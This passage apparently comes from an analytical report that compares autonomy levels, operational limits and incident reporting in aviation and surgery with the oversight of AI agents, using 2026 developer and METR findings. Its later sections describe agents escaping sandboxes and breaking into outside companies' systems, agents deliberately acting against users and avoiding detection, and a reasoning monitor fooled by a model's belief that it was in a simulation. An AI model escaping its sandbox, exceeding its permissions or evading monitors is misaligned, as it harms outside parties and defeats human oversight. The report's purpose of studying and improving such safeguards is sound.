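- At AL5, AI works without a person.

In August 2026, 26% of the work was at AL4, up from less than 1% in February. None was at AL5, and more than 90% was at AL3 or above, so at least 64% was at AL3. "Leads" suggests more independence than the AI has, because a person still gives the instruction and supervises. AL4 is also easy to misread, because it is the highest level on the software-engineering scale but only the second highest on this one.

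Anthropic reported these figures about itself and used its own models to make the ratings. The 26% also depends on how the company divided its work into tasks and weighted them. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators verify the measurements.

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, has since spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research. It found that people remain in control and that much of the recent acceleration comes from using AI as a research assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That fits an index on which most work is at AL3. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence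 METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Even if their estimate is right, it doesn't determine the model's autonomy level, because a tool can make someone much faster while that person still makes every decision.

### Task difficulty and the time horizon

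METR also produces the best-known measure of how difficult a task an agent can handle. Its *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR finds it as follows:

1. Time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software.
2. Have the agent attempt the same tasks.
3. Fit a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the time people needed.
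4. Find the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

A horizon of four hours refers to tasks that would take a person four hours. The agent may finish such a task in twenty minutes.

The highest clear result is for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's finding that the model could work for "at least" 16 hours, at the upper end of what METR can measure without new tasks. To replace this lower bound with an estimate, METR would need longer tasks and would have to time people doing them.

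METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The upper limit of the 50% estimate was more than 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited test data.

These two points are enough to reconstruct the curve. If *h* is the 50% horizon and *t* is the length of a task, the success rate is

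*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

With *h* = 289 minutes and *p* = 0.8 at *t* = 27 minutes, *b* is about 0.58. The same curve then gives the task length for any other success rate.

| Success rate | Task length for a skilled person |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | About 7 minutes |
| 99% | About 7 seconds |

The last two rows are extrapolations, and the 7-second figure is too uncertain to rely on, but they show how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required reliability rises. Even 99% is a low standard where a failure can hurt someone, and surgeons already avoid bile duct injuries more reliably than that.

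An agent can fail a test without doing harm, for instance by leaving the task unfinished. The horizon doesn't distinguish an agent that stops and reports a problem from one that deletes the data and reports success. The length of a task also doesn't reflect its danger. Deleting a customer database takes an engineer a few seconds, so this measure ranks it among the easiest tasks.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that capability benchmarks may not reflect how far companies actually automate their research. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI estimates how often its agents succeed without help on its own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, their success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring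 training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. OpenAI's tasks and models differ from METR's, so these results don't contradict a 16-hour horizon, but they do show that a team can't predict an agent's success from the length of a task alone.

A team grading an agent can measure a task's complexity by how long it takes a skilled human, along with the number of subtasks and the knowledge they require. The team should then compare that time with the agent's time horizon at the success rate the job needs, which will rarely be 50%.

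### How people supervise agents

Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, about half a working week. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn on automatic approval.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used data from late 2025 and early 2026 to examine how people use full automatic approval of an AI agent's actions. People with fewer than 50 sessions used it about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

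Anthropic concludes that experienced users approve less and monitor more. In the terms used earlier for surgeons and pilots, they move from approving each action to watching with an override. This is plausible, but an interruption doesn't always mean that someone noticed a mistake. Users made 32% of their interruptions to supply missing technical context or a correction, and 17% because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If those shares also hold for experienced users, they correct or inform the agent in about 3 turns out of 100. The data don't include how many turns needed a correction, so they can't measure how well users supervise the agent.

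A person can easily watch an agent through the median turn, which lasts 45 seconds, but few people would watch a screen closely for 45 minutes. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter.

Claude Code also stops on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. This looks like the ability Mirsky requires at L3. But Anthropic cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

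Outside Claude Code, Anthropic examined nearly a million *tool calls* by agents that other companies had built on Claude. A tool call is a single action, such as running a program or sending a message. People appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls. Claude classified the calls, and a check found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably lower. Involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones. Only 0.8% of calls appeared to be irreversible. Almost half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can test the result before using it, so these averages may not apply to agents in medicine or finance.

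When there are too many agents for people to watch, other software has to monitor them. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. A monitoring program checks every action before the agent carries it out. It made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about 21,000 actions, or one in 47,000. The system also flags about 100,000 records a week for review, and about 50 of those reach a person. This resembles the delegated oversight in EASA's proposal for Level 3. The low blocking rate could mean that the agents rarely attempt anything dangerous or that the monitor often misses it. To find out which, Anthropic would have to plant known dangerous actions and count how many the monitor stops.

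### What is missing for the environment

Software has no accepted equivalent of runway visual range. Mitchell and colleagues say agents differ partly in their "action surface", the digital or physical spaces where they can operate, but listing those spaces doesn't show how difficult each one is.

Anthropic's analysis of tool calls is closer to a rating of harm than to a rating of the environment. Anthropic used Claude to score groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 4.8 for risk and 2.9 for autonomy, while sending meeting reminders scored 1.7 for risk and 7.6 for autonomy. The scores are rough, and some of the actions may have been simulated.

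A team can adapt the ALFUS measures of the environment by asking:

- Who else can change the files or data while the agent is working?
- Can the agent see the effects of its actions, or do some commands fail silently?
- How many of the commands open to it would do damage?
- Can outsiders put text where the agent will read it? A web page can contain instructions that an agent mistakes for its user's.

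The team can then declare limits that a computer can check, such as no internet access, no real customer data and a backup less than an hour old.

### One coding agent in three settings

An online shop is charging some customers twice, and its owners give the problem to a coding agent. A skilled engineer would need two hours to find and fix the fault. The agent uses the same model and the same tools for reading files, editing code and running commands in every setting. The figures and scores in this example are illustrative.

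In the first setting, the agent works for 40 minutes in an isolated copy of the shop's software, with made-up orders and no internet connection. Nobody watches, and an engineer reads the result afterwards.

In the second, the agent works in the company's shared code repository, which other engineers are changing at the same time. It proposes a change after 40 minutes, and an engineer reviews the change for 30 minutes before accepting it. People are therefore involved for 30 of the 70 minutes, or 43% of the time.

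In the third, the agent has access to the production systems customers use. It also has to release the fix and refund the customers, which brings the job to three hours for a skilled person. An engineer spends a minute and a half checking and approving each of its 60 commands, or 90 minutes in total. The agent's own work takes another 40 minutes, so people are involved for 90 / 130 = 69% of the time.

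| | Test copy | Repository with review | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity, 0–10 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Environmental complexity, 0–10 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Human independence, 0–10 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Supervisor's part | Reads the result | Reviews the finished change | Approves each command |
| User role | L5, observer | L4, approver | L4, approver |
| Harm from an error | Lost time | A faulty shop, if the review misses it | Wrong payments or lost orders, at once |
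| Fallback | Delete the copy | Reject or undo the change | Restore a backup and correct payments by hand |

The model has no fixed level in this example. Its profile is (4, 1, 9) in the test copy, (4, 4, 4) in the repository and (6, 8, 2) in production. Anthropic likewise describes autonomy as "not a fixed property of a model or system". Like the washing machine, the agent scores highest for independence where its surroundings are simplest. The user role is L4 whether the engineer makes one decision, as in the repository, or 60, as in production.

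The same error rate also has different consequences in each setting. If the agent had the success curve of Claude Opus 4.5, it would fix the fault in about 63% of attempts at the two-hour task. In the test copy, the other 37% would lose only the time needed to try again. In the repository, if the agent submits every attempt and the reviewer catches nine out of ten bad fixes, about 4% of attempts would put a bad fix into the shop's code. In production, the agent would fail at the three-hour job about 43% of the time, and the engineer would have to recognise a harmful command before approving it.

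Suppose the engineer gets tired of approving commands and turns on automatic approval. The agent's independence in production rises from 2 to about 9, and the user becomes an L5 observer. The model, the task and the environment stay the same. The agent now issues a command every 40 seconds on average, and a command that deletes a table of orders runs in less than a second, too fast for the user to veto. The off switch still works, but the shop's protection now comes from the backup and any limits on which commands the agent has permission to run. If the backup runs every hour, the shop could lose up to an hour of orders.

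On average, 0.8% of commands are irreversible. At that rate, an agent that makes 60 tool calls per job would take about one irreversible action every two jobs (60 × 0.008 ≈ 0.5). The rate is probably higher in production, where agents may issue refunds or message customers, because those actions are hard to undo.

The company should therefore attach any label to the setting, for example "L4 for changes to the repository, with review". If it later switches to a stronger model, the task and environment scores stay the same, and the independence score changes only if people step in less. The company would still have to retest the reviewer, because a stronger model's mistakes may be rarer and harder to spot.

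## Which lessons carry over to AI systems

Five practices from aviation and surgery might help with AI systems: rating the autonomy of each function instead of the whole product, enforcing limits on the conditions in which a system operates, requiring stronger evidence where the possible harm is greater, expanding a system's permissions in stages, and retesting after a change. For example, a company might retest its AI code reviewer after changing the underlying model, much as an airline retrains pilots for a new cockpit. AI companies have tried versions of all five practices, with mixed results.

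### Grading a function instead of a product

An automatic landing system is approved for landing in stated conditions, so pilots can't treat that approval as permission for other uses. The equivalent for an AI agent is a grade for one use, such as making reviewed changes to a code repository.

Anthropic already treats the same model differently in different uses. Its released models run with *classifiers*, separate programs that block prohibited requests, such as requests to write malicious software. Organisations that test the models' hacking abilities get versions with these safeguards reduced. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets rules for these testers that don't apply to customers who use the fully safeguarded versions. A single grade for the model would be wrong for either the testers or the customers.

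The main obstacle is that language models are general-purpose. The maker of a milling robot knows that it will mill bone, but the maker of a language model can't list everything that customers will ask it to do. A company that deploys an agent knows more about how it will be used. EASA suggests that aviation authorities ask applicants what task a system supports, which decisions it may influence and what it shouldn't be used for. The online shop could quickly answer these questions about its coding agent, but it would still depend on the model's developer for information about how the model behaves in general.

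### Enforcing an operational domain

Visibility limits keep airliners out of fog that their equipment can't handle. The equivalent for an AI agent is a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment, together with a list of what the agent may access and do.

In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic gained unauthorised access to the systems of real outside companies during security tests, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and an assessment by Anthropic. OpenAI's agents got past the controls that isolated them, while Anthropic's agents had an open internet connection because of a misconfiguration.

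In both cases the declared domain was stricter than the real one. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Landing in fog has several layers, the last being the crew's check at the decision height. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to add layers of their own:

1. Check the isolation before every evaluation.
2. Have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox under close human supervision, and tell it to stop and report if it gets out.
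3. Confirm that the task has a solution.
4. State in the instructions which targets and actions are in scope.
5. Monitor each run as it happens, and end it if the agent leaves the scope.

The wording of instructions also matters. Anthropic wants testers to tell a model not to access the internet, rather than tell it that it has no access. If the sandbox fails, the claim about access becomes false, but the instruction still applies.

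The third item on the list is the fallback. OpenAI found that none of its models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its test, and that agents working on these tasks accounted for a substantial part of the problem. Pilots who can't land have a standard procedure for climbing away. An agent that can't finish its task needs an equally acceptable way to stop, and its training has to reward using it.

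Even with these changes, the aviation practice doesn't transfer completely. An autopilot's limits only have to guard against mistakes, because it doesn't look for ways to land in thicker fog than they allow. A capable agent that is stuck may look for a way out of its sandbox, so engineers have to build the sandbox to withstand deliberate attempts to escape.

### Matching the evidence to the harm

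Aviation uses assurance levels to concentrate its effort on systems whose failure would kill people. An AI company could likewise require much more evidence of reliability for an agent that issues refunds than for one that drafts product descriptions. Companies can already rate the harm a failure would cause, and Anthropic's extra rules for testers are a simple example of stricter precautions for a more dangerous use.

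The evidence needed for dangerous uses is hard to produce. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), a paper on certifying neural networks in aviation, cites a review that found no single method sufficient at all levels of criticality. Mathematical proof, monitoring during use and restrictions on the design each meet only some of the objectives. The paper studies a collision-avoidance system, whose job engineers can describe precisely, but nobody can describe as completely what a general-purpose agent should do.

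Testing doesn't yet fill this gap. Anthropic recreated elements of the 2026 incidents in simulation, including a security exercise with no solution inside its permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs of that exercise, and two newer models did similar things about 30% of the time. The scenarios were designed to provoke this behaviour, so the figures aren't failure rates for ordinary work, and Anthropic is unsure how concerning the 30% is. But its pre-release tests hadn't shown that misbehaviour this severe was possible.

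A company can sometimes limit the harm instead of proving that the agent is reliable. Suppose a small conventional program, which engineers know how to test, limits the shop's agent to refunds of $50 per order and $500 per day. The shop can then lose at most $500 a day to bad refunds, however often the agent is wrong. This method doesn't work for harm that nobody can cap, such as a private message sent to the wrong person.

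### Testing the supervisor

Simulator trials can test a safety case's claim that pilots will recover from a particular failure. The equivalent test for an AI agent is to plant known harmful actions and check whether its supervisor, human or software, catches them, as suggested earlier for Anthropic's monitoring program.

Anthropic has similarly checked whether its monitoring software would have caught the 2026 incidents. The classifiers that ship with one released model would have blocked the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth, and those that check automatic actions in products like Claude Code would have blocked two of them. Another monitor reads an agent's *chain of thought*, the reasoning the model writes as it works. It missed the most serious incident because it concluded from the agent's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

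That failure resembles a co-pilot who accepts the captain's explanation without looking at the instruments. A company could guard against it with a second monitor that sees the AI system's actions but not its reasoning. The company would still have to test the two monitors together, since they may share other weaknesses.

Three incidents are also a small sample. By the formula used for the surgical trials, catching all three is compatible with missing up to 63% of such incidents. Developers who already know what went wrong can tune a monitor to find it, so a fair test needs failures they haven't seen.

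People need testing as well. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Counting only the software's warnings would not have revealed these mistakes.

### Widening permission in stages

Twin-engined airliners show how permission can grow with experience. US rules long kept most of them within 60 minutes' flight of an airport, in case an engine failed. In 1985 the FAA began to allow 120 minutes for airlines and aircraft with a good enough record, and in 1988 it added a 180-minute limit. The guideline for engine shutdowns in flight was about one per 20,000 engine hours for the 120-minute limit and one per 50,000 for the 180-minute limit.

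Regulators sometimes approve a system before it has a service record. The Boeing 777 received its 180-minute approval in 1995, before it had carried a paying passenger, based on its design and a long test programme. Air traffic control also relies on trials before use. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which proposes a framework for human oversight, reports that most organisations monitor changes to their systems carefully, and that a change often has to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident.

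The shop could begin by reviewing every change its coding agent proposes. After 299 small changes in a row without a serious fault, it would have 95% confidence that the fault rate for such changes was below 1%, and it might then let the agent make small changes without review. An agent could build this record in weeks, while a surgical robot might need years. The record would provide no evidence about large changes, and the shop would have to restore the reviews if faults began to appear.

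Users of coding agents already grant more permission as they gain experience, but mostly by turning on automatic approval when they feel ready. Anthropic took a more formal approach to restarting the tests it paused after the incidents. It resumed outside security evaluations under the new rules and restarted most of the affected training, but kept some high-risk training environments paused until people could review them. It based these stages on precautions, and the next step would be to base them on a recorded failure rate.

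An AI system's past record is hard to apply once its model is replaced. When an airline replaces an engine part, engineers can assess which earlier operating hours still count because they know what the part does. Retraining a neural network may change its behaviour in any situation, and there is no accepted rule for deciding how many of the shop's 299 earlier successes still count.

### Incident reporting in aviation

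A record of experience is useful only if somebody notices the failures and passes them on. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a controller's clearance and descended too early. Investigators learned that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines.

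The FAA responded by paying for a reporting system that NASA would run, because NASA doesn't punish pilots. The system opened in April 1976 on four principles: it would be voluntary, confidential, non-punitive and independent (NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System, *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies*, 2026).

Pilots have a strong reason to use it. Under the conditions in NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if:

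- the violation was inadvertent;
- it didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
- the pilot sent in a report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.

Two analysts read each report within five working days. They may phone the reporter for details. They then remove everything that could identify the reporter and eventually destroy the original report. If a report describes a continuing hazard, such as a confusing chart, they alert whoever can correct it. The system received about 400 reports a month at first and now usually gets more than 10,000. It has issued over 8,150 alerts from more than 2.3 million reports, or about one for every 280.

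Its analysts can't order anyone to fix a problem, and they can't calculate how often something happens because reporting is voluntary. But the reports have changed how aviation works. For instance, they contributed to renaming the "pilot not flying" the "pilot monitoring", which describes that pilot's job.

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents and is separate from both the FAA and the Department of Transportation (NTSB, 2024). Investigators collect flight logs and maintenance records and interview people. NTSB's *The Investigative Process* describes how the Board can make companies *parties* to an investigation, so that an aircraft's manufacturer can supply its expertise. The Board's five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, vote on the probable cause. NTSB doesn't assign blame or liability, or allow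 questions about them at its hearings.

*Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on AI governance, argues that operators, regulators and investigators must be separate, because otherwise operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

### Device reports and their gaps

Medicine has a larger but less informative reporting system. The FDA receives over two million reports a year of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that may involve a medical device, according to its *MDR Data Files*. It has published such reports since 1999 in a database called MAUDE and is moving that data to a new system in 2026.

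Nobody can calculate a robot's failure rate from these reports. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns that many events go unreported, some reports are inaccurate, nobody has verified that the device caused the harm, and nobody knows how often it was used. Suppose one surgical robot has 200 reports from 100,000 operations and another has 20 from 2,000. The second has fewer reports but a higher rate, at 10 per thousand operations compared with 2.

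The public database also used to omit many events. Kaiser Health News' *Hidden Harm* revealed that at least 1.1 million incidents since 2016 had gone into an internal FDA repository instead of appearing individually in MAUDE. The repository included serious injuries and malfunctions for about 100 kinds of device, including surgical staplers, though manufacturers still had to report deaths publicly. The FDA has since released the summary reports from 1999 to April 2019. An AI reporting system with a similar exemption could make a common fault look rare.

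### How AI developers disclosed incidents in 2026

The warning that airlines failed to share in 1974 has a close parallel at OpenAI. OpenAI writes that an internal team saw early signs of the agents' behaviour in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related security problem in July didn't know about them or didn't grasp their importance. The company didn't connect its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

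Anthropic began looking for incidents of its own only after OpenAI's disclosure. US Rep. Casar's office complained in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but the search missed some transcripts with internet access. A fourth incident, from January, came to light in August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, using software to select 9.2 million for closer review, and found no others of similar severity.

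Transcripts give investigators of AI incidents an advantage over people who depend on a pilot's memory, but transcripts don't fully record why an agent acted. Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. After a longer analysis, Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief, and that it should have avoided strong claims based only on what the models wrote. Aviation investigators also revise early accounts, and the final report on Air France 447 took three years.

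Outside investigators had much less power than the NTSB has. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sent three people to OpenAI for six days in total. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) discloses the terms:

- OpenAI set the range of dates, and left its own investigation and planned remedies out of scope.
- OpenAI could redact any non-public information, though the investigators could say whether important material was missing.
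- METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

METR also admits that it knew it might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and invited the team back twice when the first data proved inadequate, which METR welcomed.

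Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) describes criticism of the short visit and narrow scope. A forum commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* praised the investigators' work but said it was not independent, and asked for "NTSB-level access and editorial independence". Anthropic's later agreement with METR is broader. It runs for at least eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the incident period and lets employees share confidential information.

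| | Confidential aviation reports | NTSB investigations | FDA device reports | AI disclosures in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the facts | Pilots, controllers and other staff | Investigators, with help from companies | Manufacturers, hospitals and patients | Developers, sometimes with invited investigators |
| Who controls publication | NASA | The Board | The FDA | Mostly the developer |
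| Main gap | No failure rates | Detailed study of relatively few events | Unverified causes and unknown amount of use | No common duty to search, report or give access |

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that existing databases of AI incidents are voluntary and usually lack sensitive information such as an agent's chain of thought. Recent laws are beginning to require more. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Those researchers would need to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for causes.

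METR has started a common record. Its assessment of agents inside four companies documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) rates incidents on two scales: how far the agent knowingly exceeded its limits and how much it did to avoid detection. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that any company could have withdrawn at any point and that companies could redact non-public information.

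A confidential reporting system for people who work with AI agents could copy NASA's almost unchanged. An engineer who left a safeguard off by mistake could report it to a neutral body and receive limited protection from punishment. The protection would have to apply to the person rather than the agent, because waiving penalties gives an agent no reason to report.

### Where the comparison weakens

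A surgical robot works in a room that its team has prepared, and air traffic controllers know which aircraft are in their airspace. An agent with internet access works among systems that belong to other people, who can change them at any time and never agreed to take part in a test. It may therefore harm people who don't know it is operating and have no way to supervise or override it.

Copies of one model also tend to fail in the same way. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents and each goes wrong in 1% of its working hours. If they fail independently, about 10 go wrong in a typical hour, and a team that can deal with 20 will nearly always cope. If the failures share a cause, all 1,000 agents may go wrong in the same hour after 99 hours without a failure, which is the same average rate but far more than the team can handle at once. METR found that roughly 700 agents took part in the attack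 on Hugging Face, while each of the Anthropic runs involved only one. Tests on single agents wouldn't show how a large group behaves.

Speed makes human review harder still. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, or about one every 12 seconds. At a minute and a half each, a reviewer would need 440 hours, or 11 working weeks, to check them all. METR's investigators had to hand much of their analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. At this speed, limits that work without a person, such as the cap on refunds, matter more than an override.

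Evidence about an AI model goes out of date quickly when the developer updates the model often. If an assessment starts at release and takes three months, and the developer replaces the model after four, the results describe the current model for only one month. Assessing a company's safeguards and practices at regular intervals may work better than assessing each model at release, provided that someone still tests each new model for dangerous changes.

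The hardest difference to deal with is that a model may recognise a test. A wing bends the same way in a test rig as in flight. Software can behave differently when tested, even without AI. Volkswagen's engineers wrote programs that detected emissions tests and made its diesel cars run cleaner during them. A language model might change its behaviour during a test without anyone having planned it.

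Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. In Anthropic's simulated replica of its most serious incident, two newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true. In a real system, they might have stopped, or they might have persuaded themselves that it was simulated too, as Mythos 5 had apparently done. Researchers can't determine which from the replica, even with more runs.

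### Whether AI needs aviation-style certification

Supporters of aviation's approach can point to the 2026 incidents. The companies chose what to test, discovered some of the failures months late and decided how much outsiders could see. Certification would put the burden of proof on the developer before release, and a regulator could refuse permission. *Beyond Training* cites the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis, who wants the EU AI Act's reporting rules to separate reports from liability and create independent investigators, as aviation does.

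These proposals are narrower than certification, and *Beyond Training* finds aviation most informative about incident reporting. It also cites Vermeer, who compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering and found that each offers some lessons but none is a complete template. EASA doesn't suggest that other authorities copy its model unchanged.

A slow approval process could also keep a worse system in use. In Anthropic's simulation, the newer models took harmful actions much less often than the older one. If certification had delayed the newer models by six months, customers would have spent those months using the model that did worse on this test. Aviation has the same problem when an urgent fix needs approval, but its software changes far less often.

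The objection about delay is strongest for low-harm uses, which would face light requirements under aviation's own system. The objection that nobody knows how to certify a general-purpose agent is strongest for high-harm uses, but supporters of certification can also use it, by arguing that an agent shouldn't have a permission if its developer can't produce the evidence. That is a reasonable argument for restricting an agent that could change a patient's drug dose without review, but a poor one for withholding an agent that sorts meeting notes.

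Certification works better for specific functions that could cause serious harm than for entire models. Independent investigation is appropriate for developers because one model's failure can affect many functions at once. Investigation also doesn't require prior agreement on what makes a model safe.

On the evidence so far, the five practices are at different stages:

| Practice | How far AI companies can use it | What is missing |
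|---|---|---|
| Grading a function | Usable now | Deployers have to name the function and grade it again when its setting changes |
| Enforcing an operational domain | Declaring limits is usable now; enforcing them on capable agents needs new methods | Boundaries that hold when an agent searches for gaps |
| Testing the supervisor | Needs new methods | Realistic failures that the supervisor hasn't seen, at the speed agents work |
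| Widening permission in stages | Needs new methods, except for narrow tasks with an unchanged model | A rule for which experience still counts after an update |
| Matching the evidence to the harm | No basis yet for the most severe harms, though rating harm is possible now | Tests that predict how a model will behave in real use |
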